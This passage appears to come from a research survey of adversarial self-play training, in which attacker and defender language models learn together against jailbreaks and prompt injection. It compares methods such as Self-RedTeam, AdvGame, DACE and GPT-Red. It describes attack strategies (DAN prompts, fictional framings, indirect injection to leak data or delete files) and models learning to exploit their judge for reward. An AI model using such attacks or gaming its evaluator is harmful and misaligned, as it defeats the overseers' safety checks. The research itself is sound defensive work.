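Any further safety training might have reduced attack success, so Liu and colleagues tested whether the opponent was responsible by also training the same models in the defender role only, on fixed requests. The table gives the results for the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model. DAN prompts are well-known human-written jailbreaks that tell the model to play a character without rules. The last column shows how often a judge preferred the model's answers to GPT-4o's on ordinary requests.

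| Training | Attack success, disguised requests | Attack success, DAN prompts | Look-alikes answered | Conversation win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 74.2 | 21.7 | 99.2 | 36.9 |
| Defender only | 51.4 | 12.2 | 98.3 | 22.5 |
| Self-play | 27.2 | 4.0 | 95.5 | 21.0 |
| Self-play without private reasoning | 30.8 | 8.2 | 94.8 | 37.7 |
| Defender only, with supervised data | 50.5 | 10.4 | 98.8 | 35.5 |
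| Self-play, with supervised data | 37.2 | 10.6 | 96.9 | 38.1 |

On disguised requests, self-play had a larger advantage over defender-only training without the supervised data (27.2% against 51.4%) than with it (37.2% against 50.5%), so using that data to preserve conversational ability made the self-play model somewhat less robust.

On DAN prompts, self-play with supervised data did better than defender-only training for only one of the five models, the Llama model without safety training. For the other four, the two methods' rates were within one percentage point of each other. Without the supervised data, self-play helped all three Qwen models against DAN prompts but made the ordinary Llama model worse.

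The two training setups also differ in more than one way. Defender-only models appear to have trained only on the plain seeds, whereas self-play exposed the defender to disguised requests and used 50% more training samples. Some of the benefit may therefore come simply from training on disguised requests, which a fixed attacker could also supply.

### Mixed results for private reasoning

Without supervised data, self-play cut the 14-billion-parameter model's conversation win rate from 36.9% to 21.0%. Defender-only training lowered it almost as much, so the opponent did not cause the drop. Self-play without private reasoning raised the win rate slightly, and it also gave the other four models higher win rates than self-play with reasoning did. The supervised data therefore seems mainly to offset the drop caused by training the model to answer in the reasoning format.

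The benefit of private reasoning depends on the model. After self-play with reasoning, ordinary Llama answered 85.2% of harmless requests that resembled harmful ones, compared with 52.8% after self-play without it. For the 7- and 14-billion-parameter Qwen models, the difference was about one percentage point. Reasoning also made those two models somewhat harder to attack with disguised requests, but it made the smallest Qwen model much easier to attack, raising the success rate from 31.6% to 51.0%.

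Other teams have also had mixed results from requiring models to reason. When Wen and colleagues required MAGIC's defender to reason, the share of harmless requests it answered in one test fell from 94.5% to 70.0%, so they kept the requirement only for the attacker. In *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games*, Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues (2026) found that even the attacker did slightly better without the requirement, judging by how well the defender trained against it performed.

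### Attacks spread over a conversation

Self-RedTeam trains only on exchanges of one request and one response. Liu and colleagues also tested the three Qwen models against X-Teaming, an automated attacker that splits a harmful goal into innocent-looking questions over several turns. It tried ten plans for each of 50 harmful goals. Its success rate fell from 88% to 62% for the smallest model, from 88% to 80% for the middle one, and from 76% to 66% for the largest. The middle model's improvement is a difference of only four goals out of 50.

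Wen and colleagues repeated this kind of test on the published 7-billion-parameter Self-RedTeam model. They counted a goal as reached if any of ten strategies worked. The attacker reached 89.9% of its goals against Self-RedTeam and 94.9% against the original model. The share of individual attack prompts that succeeded barely changed, from 50.7% to 50.4%. MAGIC's defender did better but still failed on 85.4% of the goals.

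### Two models whose interests are not opposite

Paulus and colleagues reject two of Self-RedTeam's main choices. Their method, AdvGame, trains the attacker and defender as separate models in a non-zero-sum game.

They object to shared weights partly because a model that can write harmful attacks when given the right instruction is unsafe to release as a defender. Liu and colleagues acknowledge a version of this risk and suggest telling the released model to refuse instructions that resemble the attacker's, monitoring it with a safety classifier, and restricting who can download it.

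The objection to opposite rewards concerns gibberish. AdvGame's defender should deflect harmful requests by offering safe information on a related subject and comply with harmless ones. The invented scores below illustrate the case of a harmful request, with a judge rating responses from 0 to 10.

| Defender's response | Rating as a deflection | Rating as compliance | Reward for an attacker with opposite interests | Reward for AdvGame's attacker |
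|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe, related information | 9 | 1 | −9 | 1 |
| Harmful answer | 0 | 9 | 0 | 9 |
| Gibberish | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

An attacker whose interests are opposite to the defender's gets as much reward for making the defender produce gibberish as for getting a harmful answer, so it will pursue whichever is easier. The same problem arises with harmless requests, because gibberish doesn't fulfill those either. Paulus and colleagues expect such an attacker to settle for confusing the defender, which would then get little practice against real jailbreaks.

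The solution is to swap the two criteria, so the attacker gets a higher reward when the defender complies on a harmful seed or deflects on a harmless one. Gibberish causes neither error, so the attacker can succeed only by making the defender mistake one kind of request for the other.

### Comparing answers instead of grading them

AdvGame's judge compares two texts and picks the better one, rather than giving ratings like those in the invented example. Paulus and colleagues consider this more reliable than asking a language model for a number. For each seed, the attacker writes two versions, and the defender writes two responses to each. The judge picks the better response to each version, then compares the two winning responses to decide which attack was better. An attack that changes the seed's intent loses to one that preserves it.

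Each model then learns from its winners and losers through direct preference optimisation (DPO), a standard method for learning from comparisons. For the defender, let w be the winning response and l the losing one. Let R(w) be the probability that the current model would write w, divided by the probability that the original model would, and define R(l) in the same way. Training minimises

−log σ(β [log R(w) − log R(l)]),

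where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) and β is 0.1. At the start both ratios are 1 and the loss is log 2, or about 0.693. If the model then doubles the probability of w and halves that of l, the loss falls to about 0.626. Because the formula compares the model with its original version, it also limits how far the model moves away from ordinary readable text.

Copies of the two models generate the attacks and responses, using weights that are running averages over training. The averaging keeps each model from overreacting to its opponent's latest change, and the averaged copies are also the final models.

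### AdvGame's results

Paulus and colleagues compared AdvGame with Self-RedTeam on the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model and the 8-billion-parameter Llama model. The first four rows of the table give attack success rates in percent, and the last row gives the share of harmless requests resembling harmful ones that the model answered.

| Test | Qwen, original | Qwen, Self-RedTeam | Qwen, AdvGame | Llama, original | Llama, Self-RedTeam | Llama, AdvGame |
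|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disguised harmful requests | 69.6 | 41.1 | 8.5 | 58.6 | 11.5 | 6.4 |
| DAN prompts | 36.3 | 36.3 | 10.3 | 49.3 | 32.3 | 42.0 |
| Repeated rewording | 45.0 | 37.2 | 7.2 | 42.5 | 23.7 | 9.1 |
| Optimised strings | 61.6 | 23.4 | 25.3 | 42.8 | 25.3 | 24.4 |
| Look-alikes answered | 100.0 | 98.4 | 94.4 | 98.8 | 72.8 | 69.9 |

AdvGame did far better against repeated rewording, in which an attacking model revises its request after seeing each response. It did no better overall against optimised strings, which are sequences of characters that an algorithm finds using the defender's weights. Paulus and colleagues aimed their training at attacks in ordinary language and suggest that filters could catch unreadable ones. They ran both the rewording and string attacks directly on each trained model, but with default settings, which is a milder test than the tailored attacks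 of Nasr and colleagues.

The Llama results are less impressive. AdvGame's model refused 30% of the harmless look-alikes and remained vulnerable to DAN prompts. Paulus and colleagues attribute this to a weak attacker that produced too few difficult harmless requests. They also trained a Llama model with Self-RedTeam, and it had a similar problem, though Liu and colleagues had reported that theirs answered 93.6% of the look-alikes. The method's results may therefore vary considerably between training runs or measurement methods.

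AdvGame also used far more computation. Its runs could take up to 48 hours on 16 graphics processors, while Self-RedTeam's took about two to four hours on four of the same type. AdvGame's judges were larger, with 32 billion parameters for Qwen and 70 billion for Llama, compared with 7 billion for Self-RedTeam's judge, WildGuard.

### Which parts of AdvGame mattered

Paulus and colleagues removed parts of AdvGame one at a time, using the Qwen model. The HarmBench column covers attacks that other researchers had already generated against other models, using HarmBench's collection of harmful requests. In the version labelled GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), the judge grades each response separately, and training favours responses that score above the average for the same prompt. All figures are attack success rates in percent.

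| Version | HarmBench | Disguised requests | DAN prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full AdvGame | 4.7 | 8.5 | 10.3 |
| Attacker doesn't learn better attacks | 5.1 | 16.6 | 15.0 |
| Separate grades instead of comparisons | 14.1 | 30.8 | 20.7 |
| No averaged models | 19.9 | 49.5 | 25.0 |
| GRPO instead of DPO | 14.9 | 22.3 | 31.7 |

Removing the averaged models hurt the first two measures most, and grading responses separately also hurt results a lot. With separate grades, the models' training scores looked better but their test results got worse, which suggests that they had learned to exploit the judge's mistakes. But averaging does not always fix instability. When Paulus and colleagues added it to the GRPO version, attack success on disguised requests rose from 22.3% to 55.6%.

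Keeping the attacker fixed mattered less, though it still doubled attack success on disguised requests. Wen and colleagues found the opposite for MAGIC. Their defender gave harmful responses to 12.7% of disguised requests when it trained against a fixed attacker and 19.8% when the attacker learned too. But training against a learning attacker reduced over-refusal. In one test, the defender trained this way answered 94.5% of harmless requests, compared with 81.2% for the one trained against a fixed attacker.

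### Are opposite rewards a mistake?

None of these experiments isolates the effect of opposite rewards. The GRPO version of AdvGame has the training algorithm closest to Self-RedTeam's, but it also uses different rewards, separate models and a larger judge. On the Qwen model, its attack success rate on disguised requests was 22.3%, compared with 41.1% for Self-RedTeam. On HarmBench the rates were closer, at 14.9% and 16.8%. On Llama, the GRPO version let almost no attacks through but answered fewer than half of the harmless requests that resembled harmful ones.

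The argument about gibberish also applies less to Self-RedTeam than to AdvGame's own criteria with the sign reversed. Self-RedTeam's judge would probably label gibberish as neither harmful nor a refusal. By the scoring in the first table, the attacker would earn 0 for gibberish on a harmful request, compared with −2 for a refusal and 2 for a harmful answer. On a harmless request, gibberish would earn it −2, the lowest possible score. An attacker that cannot get harmful answers could still learn to elicit gibberish instead of refusals on harmful requests.

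Other systems have done well with largely opposite rewards. In Bullwinkel and colleagues' AdvGRPO, the attacker's main reward on a harmful request is a score A between 0 and 1, and the defender's is 1 − A. A response earns the attacker points only if it is relevant to the harmful goal, so opposite rewards need not encourage gibberish, provided that the judge measures the right thing.

Bullwinkel and colleagues used AdvGRPO to train the same Qwen defender as the other teams. They reported an attack success rate of 31.7% on disguised requests, against 8.5% for AdvGame. The two figures are not directly comparable because they copied AdvGame's from Paulus and colleagues, who used a different judge. The original Qwen model's attack success rate was 85.9% in one evaluation and 69.6% in the other. AdvGRPO was stable, although Paulus and colleagues had found GRPO unstable in their own setup.

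### Should the two roles share weights?

The clearest evidence against sharing weights between attacker and defender comes from Llama. Liu and colleagues found that it refused to write 25.3% of the attacks they sampled, because its caution as a defender carried over into the attacker role. The Qwen models refused about 0.1%. Llama still became safer overall, so the refusals wasted some practice but didn't prevent progress. Paulus and colleagues avoided the problem by using a Llama model without safety training as the attacker, which is possible only if the defender has its own weights.

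Wen and colleagues argue that opposite goals pull shared weights in conflicting directions. MAGIC uses separate models but keeps the main rewards opposite, so it is a useful comparison. On the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, disguised requests succeeded 19.8% of the time against MAGIC, compared with 44.2% against the published Self-RedTeam model. However, MAGIC's attacker was first trained on thousands of worked examples of attacks, and the judge in this test was also used in MAGIC's training. With GPT-4o as the judge, MAGIC did better against all five automated attacks tested, but by smaller margins of about 4 to 12 percentage points.

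Wang and colleagues report the opposite effect. Their method uses one model as both attacker and defender and replays past failures. Without sharing, all four models they tested were more vulnerable to all six attacks. On Qwen, for example, the success rate of repeated rewording rose from 2.4% to 6.9%. This is evidence against the claim that sharing must hurt, but the method trained only on harmful goals, which makes the defender's task simpler.

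Separate models also allow the attacker to be larger than the defender. When Bullwinkel and colleagues replaced a 7-billion-parameter attacker with a 14-billion-parameter one, attack success on disguised requests fell from 31.7% to 21.2%, but the defender also answered fewer harmless requests that resembled harmful ones, 88.8% instead of 95.6%. The attacker's early skill may also matter. When the larger attacker started without prior training, the defender soon dominated, since resisting weak attacks is easier than inventing good ones. Over three runs of each version, attack success averaged 32.1% without the prior training and 21.8% with it, but the runs without it varied so much that the size of the benefit is uncertain.

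## What goes wrong when an attacker and a defender model learn together?

When an attacker and a defender train together, researchers usually track how often the current attacker beats the current defender. This rate can fall because the defender has improved, but it can also fall even when the attacker has stopped trying most kinds of attack, the defender has lost its resistance to attacks that the attacker no longer uses, or the judge is labelling harmful answers as safe.

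### Defining collapse and forgetting

Yu, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *DACE*, formally define attacker collapse and defender forgetting. They sort attacks into a grid of 120 cells, which combines 12 subjects, such as violent crime or elections, with 10 styles, such as role play or misspelling. If p₁, p₂, … are the shares of the attacker's attacks that fall in each cell, the entropy is

H = −(p₁ log p₁ + p₂ log p₂ + …).

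The entropy H of the attacks over the 120 cells is 0 if every attack falls in one cell and log 120, or about 4.79, if the attacks are spread evenly. The attacker has collapsed if H / log 120 falls below a chosen threshold. An attacker that divides its attacks equally among 12 cells scores 0.52.

For forgetting, they take the attacks that succeeded at an earlier training step t₀. Let S(x, t) be the probability that attack x succeeds against the defender at step t. The defender has forgotten if the average of

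S(x, t) − S(x, t₀)

over those attacks exceeds a small tolerance.

This definition misses a lot of forgetting, because it compares the defender with its state when the attacks were working. Suppose some attacks succeed 80% of the time at step 100, 10% at step 150, after the defender has trained on them, and 60% at step 300. The defender has lost most of what it learned, but the average change in the attacks' success rate since step 100 is −20 percentage points. A comparison with step 150 would reveal the loss. In their experiments, Yu and colleagues more simply measure how often old successful attacks work against the final defender.

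They argue that the two failures make each other worse. A narrow attacker trains the defender against only a few kinds of attack, so the defender can become less resistant to the others. The attacker then earns reward by concentrating on these new weak spots, which narrows the defender's training again.

### Attackers that narrow

Bullwinkel and colleagues found that AdvGRPO's attackers tended to settle on a few ways of framing a request. To study this, they trained three attackers for 200 steps against a fixed model, GPT-4.1. An attacker trained without any measure to keep its framings varied almost always claimed to be writing a thriller or a crime novel.

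The other two attackers used methods that keep a model's choice of words from becoming too predictable. One method added a bonus for unpredictability, which produced some new settings, such as documentaries and training courses. These were still harmless-sounding pretexts, and the attack success rate fell from 84% to 73%. A slightly larger bonus made the attacks incoherent. The other method rebalanced the training updates and had almost no effect. Bullwinkel and colleagues conclude that the reward favours whatever framing works reliably and does not encourage the attacker to explore others.

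The defender in this test did not learn. Jaques had argued that a learning defender would keep an attacker varied, because each successful attack would soon stop working. Tava (2026), in *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, tried to reproduce the narrowing with both models learning. Each of three runs repeated this round:

1. A 14-billion-parameter Qwen attacker writes 16 attacks for each of 96 harmful requests, and training favours the attacks that succeed. The attacker does this twice.
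2. The defender, Phi-4-mini, trains to refuse the successful attacks. It also practises answering harmless requests, to limit over-refusal.

After each of its updates, the attacker wrote eight attacks for each of 26 other requests. Tava used a separate model to map the attacks to points in space, with similar texts close together, and measured the average distance between attacks on the same request. Dividing this by the average distance for the untrained attacker gives the share of diversity that remains.

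Before training, Tava defined what would count as a reduction. The share and its entire 95% confidence interval had to be below 0.75, and the attacker still had to be effective. Among other conditions, its first attempts had to succeed against the original defender at least 10 percentage points more often than before training. The table shows the checks for the three runs in order.

| Round | Diversity kept | First attempts that succeeded |
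|---|---|---|
| Before training | 1, 1, 1 | 4%, 0%, 0% |
| 4 | 1.08, 0.84, 0.79 | 42%, 4%, 35% |
| 8 | 0.67, 0.77, 0.79 | 92%, 38%, 58% |
| 12 | 0.63, 0.61, 0.63 | 85%, 58%, 77% |

All three runs first met the criterion at round 12, after 24 attacker updates. The attacker's success ended far above its starting level, although it declined after round 8 in the first run. An attacker can therefore become much more effective while its attacks become more alike.

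The size of the loss is less certain. Tava stopped training partly for budget reasons, but decided to stop after seeing that the confidence intervals had fallen below 0.75 in every run. Diversity fluctuated, and in the first run had earlier recovered from 0.66 to 0.83 within two updates, so stopping at a low point could exaggerate the decline. The attacks also grew longer, to about twice their original length in two runs, and longer attacks tend to score as more similar on this measure. When Tava compared attacks of similar length, the runs kept 0.68 to 0.72 of their diversity. The confidence intervals for these figures extended above 0.75 but stayed below 1, which supports some loss of diversity, but not necessarily as much as a quarter.

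Hypothetical and fictional framings rose from 14% of successful attacks early in training to 63% at the end, which resembles what Bullwinkel and colleagues saw. The final share varied between runs, reaching 79% in the first but only 32% in the third. Tava did not include a run with a fixed defender, so the experiment cannot show whether a learning defender slows this narrowing of attacks.

Wen and colleagues sorted the attacks that MAGIC's attacker wrote during training into 20 types. Without special preparation, the attacker came to rely on a few types. After initial training on worked examples, it developed a broader mix than the examples contained and learned to combine techniques, such as role play with translation into French.

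### A longer run of MAGIC

Wen and colleagues observed that MAGIC's defender became increasingly hard for the attacker to beat, and interpreted this as the game settling into an equilibrium. They stopped training at step 200 of a planned 300. Yu and colleagues, six of whom also worked on MAGIC, continued to step 300 and tested the attackers on four models outside the training run. The table shows the average share of 600 harmful requests for which a single rewritten prompt succeeded.

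| Attacker | Before training | Step 150 | Step 300 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAGIC | 33.46% | 43.88% | 14.33% |
| DACE | 33.46% | 63.46% | 67.71% |

By step 300, MAGIC's attacker was worse than an untrained one against all four models. It also succeeded only 3.83% of the time against its own defender. Someone who had not tested the attacker against other models could take that low rate as a sign of a strong defender.

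This is a loss of strength, whereas Tava's attackers lost variety while growing stronger. The evidence is mixed on whether MAGIC's attacker also collapsed in the sense Yu and colleagues define. In the last 15 training steps, its attacks fell in 46% of the grid's cells, compared with 88% for DACE's. But the entropy was 3.38 for MAGIC and 3.46 for DACE, so by the formal definition MAGIC's attacker was only slightly narrower. DACE's attacker rarely used most of the extra cells it reached.

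### Rewarding coverage and replaying old attacks

DACE keeps MAGIC's separate models and adds a remedy for each failure. To counter collapse, the attacker states which cell of the grid it is aiming for and earns a bonus for filling neglected cells. The bonus is

(increase in the archive's entropy) / (largest increase that any cell would give),

or 0 if the entropy falls. The archive is a store of past successful attacks. Suppose the grid had three cells, with six archived attacks in one, two in another and none in the last. An attack in the empty cell would raise the entropy by 0.286, the most possible, and earn 1. An attack in the cell with two would raise it by 0.074 and earn 0.26, while one in the fullest cell would earn nothing. The bonus is halved if the attack fails. Dividing by the largest possible increase keeps the bonus from shrinking as the archive grows.

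To counter forgetting, the defender trains on 32 archived attacks along with every 64 new ones. DACE records how often each archived attack has worked, and chooses among them by Thompson sampling, a method for balancing options known to be good against options that are still uncertain. After s successes and f failures, an attack's possible success rates p get weights proportional to

pˢ(1 − p)ᶠ.

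The method draws one rate at random for each attack, according to these weights, and replays the attacks with the highest draws. Suppose an older attack has worked 8 times out of 10 and a newer one has worked in its only trial. Their average estimated rates are 75% and 67%, so a rule that chose the higher average would always replay the older attack first. Under Thompson sampling, the newer attack gets the higher draw 42% of the time, because its true rate is much less certain.

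Old results become less informative as the defender changes, so DACE multiplies all the counts by 0.9 each round, which makes its estimate of every attack's rate less certain. It removes an attack only if the attack has had more than two trials and its estimated rate is below 45%. Replay adds about 25% overhead to each training round.

### What the remedies changed

Yu and colleagues trained versions of DACE that each lacked one remedy. They then replayed 4,000 archived attacks from around steps 100 and 300 against each version's final defender.

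| Version | Cells covered at step 300 | Success of attacks from step 100 | Success of attacks from step 300 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full DACE | 100% | 7.3% | 8.1% |
| No coverage bonus | 34.7% | 9.4% | 11.7% |
| No replay | 99.1% | 24.5% | 12.8% |

Without replay, old attacks worked about twice as often as recent ones, as would happen if the defender had forgotten how to resist them. But the table does not show how well the defender resisted the old attacks in between. The defender may never have learned to resist some of them, and replay would help with those too.

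Each remedy mainly affected the failure it was meant to fix. Without the bonus, the attacker covered about a third of the grid, but the defender still did almost as well on old attacks. Without replay, the defender did much worse on old attacks, although the attacker covered nearly every cell. Either failure can therefore occur largely without the other, which weakens the argument that they make each other worse. Yu and colleagues did not report these measures for a version with neither remedy, where any such effect should be strongest.

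Both remedies also helped on disguised harmful requests from WildJailbreak. The attack success rate was 6.8% for full DACE, 15.0% without the bonus and 16.0% without replay. Adding the grid to MAGIC without a bonus for covering it lowered the rate only from 19.8% to 19.3%. These figures all come from single training runs, though averages over three runs were almost the same for full DACE (6.9%) and MAGIC (19.7%).

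DACE also did better than MAGIC against automated attacks that searched for weaknesses in each finished defender. With GPT-4o as the judge, the attacks succeeded less often against DACE for all three models and all five search methods. The strongest search still succeeded on 42.8% of harmful requests against the 7-billion-parameter Qwen defender, compared with 54.7% for MAGIC.

Attacks spread over several turns remained a serious problem. X-Teaming, the automated multi-turn attacker, still achieved 79.1% of its goals against DACE, compared with 85.4% against MAGIC. DACE's training and grid both cover only single prompts, so broad coverage of the grid did little to reduce this weakness.

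### When the judge is wrong

A third failure is that either model can learn to exploit the judge. The defender can give harmful answers that the judge labels as safe, and the attacker can write attacks that the judge counts as successful even though they elicit nothing harmful. In both cases, training scores improve but the defender does not become safer.

One check is to score the finished models with judges not used in their training. The table gives attack success rates on WildJailbreak's disguised harmful requests for the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. MAGIC and DACE both used Qwen3Guard as the judge during training.

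| Model | Judged by Qwen3Guard | Judged by WildGuard | Judged by GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 70.1% | 86.3% | 65.6% |
| Self-RedTeam | 44.2% | 56.8% | 40.1% |
| MAGIC | 19.8% | 46.7% | 26.2% |
| DACE | 6.8% | 25.7% | 25.7% |

DACE's rate nearly quadruples under either independent judge. It still has the lowest rate in every column, but its lead over MAGIC ranges from 21 percentage points with WildGuard to half a point with GPT-4o. Self-RedTeam's rate on this model and benchmark also differs between papers. Liu and colleagues, who developed the method, reported 48.9%, while Paulus and colleagues reported 41.1%. Rates are therefore comparable only within one table, and here only within one column.

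Yu and colleagues attribute DACE's near-zero rates to scoring the model with the judge it trained against, but another of their experiments casts doubt on this explanation. When they trained DACE again with WildGuard as the judge, the resulting model's rate was 7.4% when scored by Qwen3Guard, almost as low as before. A model evidently doesn't need to train against Qwen3Guard to get a low score from it. The two classifiers may share blind spots, or Qwen3Guard may be lenient towards the kinds of answers that safety-trained models give.

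Other checks work during training. Bullwinkel and colleagues asked their judge to rate each response from 0 to 10 for relevance to the harmful goal (a), harmfulness (c) and detail (d), and calculated the attacker's main reward as

a(c + d)/200.

The attacker gets no reward for a detailed answer on another subject, because a is 0. The training also used simple rules that don't rely on the judge's scores. A defender got no reward if it replied to an English request with more than 30% non-Latin letters, since it might otherwise escape a bad score by switching languages. An attacker got no credit for the quality of its prompt if code blocks or numbered lists suggested that it had answered the harmful request itself, as attackers often did in multi-turn training.

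DACE's coverage bonus depends on the cell the attacker claims to be aiming for, so the attacker could also exploit the bonus by claiming a rare kind of attack and writing a familiar one. Yu and colleagues checked for this with a separate classifier, which they kept out of the reward so that the attacker could not learn to fool it. The classifier labeled 4,000 attacks at each of three training steps, and its labels matched the attacker's claims 94% to 96% of the time, with no steady decline.

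### Is this cycling?

In rock-paper-scissors, the players choose at the same time, so any move can lose. A defender model reads the attack before it responds, so it can in principle resist one kind of attack without becoming weaker against another. Wen and colleagues use this order of play to strengthen Self-RedTeam's theorem. They prove that if every prompt has a safe response, then under subgame perfection, where the defender responds as well as it can to every prompt, each of its responses is safe, rather than only safe on average.

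A single defender policy is then best against all attacks, so the defender doesn't get caught in a cycle. An exception arises if the attacker can rewrite a harmful request and a harmless one into the same text. MAGIC scores refusals by the original request, which the defender cannot see. If the defender refuses the ambiguous text, the attacker gains by using it for harmless requests, and if the defender answers, the attacker gains by using it for harmful ones. As in matching pennies, the two models could keep changing their strategies in response to each other indefinitely.

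Forgetting can also produce cycles, even when the game itself has none. Researchers can look for cycles by saving copies of both models during training and testing every saved attacker against every saved defender. The invented attack success rates below, in percent, show two possible outcomes. D1 to D3 are successive defenders, each trained against the attacker with the same number.

| | Progress: D1 | D2 | D3 | Cycling: D1 | D2 | D3 |
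|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Attacker 1** | 10 | 5 | 2 | 10 | 40 | 80 |
| **Attacker 2** | 30 | 10 | 5 | 80 | 10 | 40 |
| **Attacker 3** | 60 | 30 | 10 | 40 | 80 | 10 |

In both cases the current attacker beats the current defender 10% of the time throughout training, so a graph of that rate would look the same. The difference appears in the top right corner of each half. With steady progress, the oldest attacker hardly ever beats the newest defender, but with cycling it wins 80% of the time, so the next attacker would benefit from returning to the oldest one's methods.

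DACE's results follow the pattern of progress. Later attackers did better against any given defender, and later defenders did better against any given attacker. Current attackers succeeded 1.6% to 3.4% of the time, and no earlier attacker succeeded more than 1.9% of the time against a later defender. Archived attacks from step 100 succeeded 7.3% of the time, probably because the archive contains only attacks that had already worked, whereas the attackers in the cross-table wrote new ones.

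In the version of DACE without replay, old attacks start to work again, which may be half of a cycle. In a full cycle, the attacker would also return to those attacks, and the defender would relearn how to resist them while forgetting how to resist others. Yu and colleagues do not report a cross-table for this version. Tava's attackers mostly drifted towards fictional framings and did not return to their earlier mix. These studies contain evidence of forgetting but no clear case of a full cycle.

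A cross-table can also mislead if the attackers become weak. Wen and colleagues based their claim of an equilibrium partly on a table like this, in which late attackers had little success. Weak attackers would produce the same pattern, so tests on outside models are needed to distinguish them from an equilibrium. A cross-table also includes only attackers from the same training run, so it cannot show weaknesses that none of them found, like those that new adversaries exploited in KataGo after its nine rounds of training. Both Wen and colleagues and Yu and colleagues ran automated searches against their finished defenders, but neither team reports freezing a defender and training a new attacker model to beat it.

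## Does self-play work at the scale of a deployed model?

Academic teams have mostly trained small language models against each other, with at most 14 billion parameters. The models that companies release are usually larger, use tools, and read web pages, emails and files in which anyone can hide an instruction. In July 2026, OpenAI announced that it had trained an attacker called GPT-Red by self-play and had used its attacks to train the GPT-5.6 models. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes the method and the tests. OpenAI's earlier *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes how the company used reinforcement learning to find weaknesses in its browser agent.

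### How GPT-Red trains

GPT-Red specialises in prompt injection. A direct injection is a message, usually from the user, meant to override higher-priority instructions. An indirect injection is contained in material that the model reads while working, such as a search result. In both cases the defender should follow OpenAI's instruction hierarchy, in which system and developer instructions outrank the user's, and text from tools has the lowest priority.

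Wallace and colleagues made most of the training tasks by adapting ordinary ones, such as web research, email and programming, that OpenAI already used to train its models. Training repeats these steps:

1. Choose a task and a defender from a collection of models.
2. Choose where untrusted content will enter the task, such as one email, web page or file. Give the attacker a goal, for example to make the defender leak simulated private data or delete a folder.
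3. Let the attacker test drafts on the defender and revise them. When it is satisfied or runs out of time, it submits one final version.
4. Check that the final attack obeys the rules. An invalid attack earns 0.
5. Insert the attack and let the defender continue the task from that point.
6. Reward the attacker if it achieved its goal, and the defender if it resisted and completed the original task.
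7. Update both models by reinforcement learning.

The attacker usually sees the user's latest message and the content it is allowed to change. After each draft, it may also see what the defender did, the probabilities the defender assigned to its own words, and feedback from a judge. It can write programs that test many variants at once. Wallace and colleagues tested whether revising helps by giving an untrained attacker the same number of queries either to build on earlier drafts or to make independent attempts. It succeeded more often when it built on earlier drafts, especially when it had many queries.

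The validity check stops the attacker from winning by making changes a real attacker could not make, such as altering how the search tool works. Programs and language models enforce limits on an attack's length, format and position. For jailbreaks, they also reject requests that already contain the harmful material and only ask for it in another form, such as a translation.

A defender that ignored every email and web page would be hard to attack but would also fail its tasks, so the rewards discourage that solution. The game is also usually not zero-sum, because neither side earns its reward when an attack fails but distracts the defender from its task. The theorem about safe equilibria in Self-RedTeam therefore does not cover GPT-Red's training. Some direct-injection tasks come closer to zero-sum, because a program checks whether the defender broke a rule, such as never revealing a PIN,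 and rewards whichever side succeeded.

### The size of the run

GPT-Red was trained from GPT-5.5, OpenAI's best model at the time, using about as much compute as the reinforcement learning stage of a recent GPT-5 model. Wallace and colleagues call this the largest published run of reinforcement learning for safety, but they don't give an absolute figure for the compute. By comparison, Self-RedTeam's runs took at most about four hours on four GPUs.

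Wallace and colleagues say that in their general method, the defenders learn at the same time as the attacker. But they describe the defenders in the final run as past models, up to and including GPT-5.5. Both descriptions could be true if copies of past models kept learning during the run.

GPT-5.6 was not one of these defenders. According to OpenAI's announcement, *GPT-Red* (2026), the company generated the attacks for GPT-5.6's training after GPT-Red had finished training, so GPT-5.6 learned from an attacker that no longer changed in response to it. Attack and defence also alternate across model generations, since OpenAI has used increasingly strong precursors of GPT-Red to train each production model since GPT-5.2 (according to the paper) or GPT-5.3 (according to the announcement). This resembles the alternating rounds that Tseng and colleagues tried with KataGo, except that each round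 produces a new and more capable defender.

### Did the opponent have to learn?

Wallace and colleagues tested parts of the method in smaller experiments on direct injections. The defender was a small GPT-5 model. The attacker began as a "helpful-only" model, which lacks the usual training to refuse harmful requests.

One study compared defenders trained against three kinds of attacker: a fixed model that wrote attacks from instructions alone, a fixed model that could also test its drafts, and a model that learned to attack during self-play. The defenders that faced the learning attacker improved fastest and ended up the most robust to separate test attacks. However, the two fixed models were not specifically trained to attack, so the comparison does not separate the benefit of a stronger attacker from the benefit of one that learns alongside the defender. Training defenders against a strong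 attacker that had already finished learning would separate the two, and would also be closer to how GPT-5.6 learned.

During self-play, the attacker's success rate dipped when the defender learned to resist a strategy and recovered when the attacker found another. The attacker began with plain attempts to override the system's instructions and only later developed more elaborate attacks, such as text that imitates the defender's own reasoning. This looks like the automatic curriculum that Leibo and colleagues described, but two models cycling through the same strategies could produce the same dips. Wallace and colleagues therefore tested saved attackers against saved defenders from different stages of training. With few exceptions, later attackers were better against every defender, so they had improved overall and not merely adapted to the latest opponent.

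The researchers also trained an attacker against a defender that did not learn. The attacker became good at beating that defender but did worse against other defenders, and was more likely to narrow to a few strategies. The researchers report this result without showing the data.

In preliminary self-play with a single learning defender, the attacker often still settled on a narrow class of attacks, which counts against Jaques's expectation that an adapting defender would keep the attacks varied. Adding many defenders, each robust to different attacks, gave the attacker a reason to look for each one's weaknesses. In one demonstration, an attacker trained against nine frozen models. Attacks it found for one model did not always work on the other eight, which suggests that it had learned to tailor them. Since the models were frozen, variety among defenders may help even when they do not adapt.

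### How strong is GPT-Red?

One test used scenarios from a public challenge in which people had tried to hijack tool-using agents by indirect prompt injection. GPT-Red had not trained on these scenarios or their goals. With GPT-5.1 as the defender, GPT-Red found a successful attack in 84% of the scenarios, while the human participants did so in 13%.

Much of this gap comes from being able to test drafts against the defender. GPT-5.5, the model GPT-Red started from, roughly matched the human participants when it wrote a single attack, and did much better when it could query the defender. GPT-Red did better still with the same number of queries, so its training also helped. Wallace and colleagues say people may still find kinds of attack that GPT-Red does not consider.

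In another test, GPT-Red and GPT-5.5 each tried to make a programming agent leak data in ten new scenarios. The researchers ran each attacker three times. The two made similar progress on the easy scenarios, but GPT-5.5 then stalled while GPT-Red kept finding attacks.

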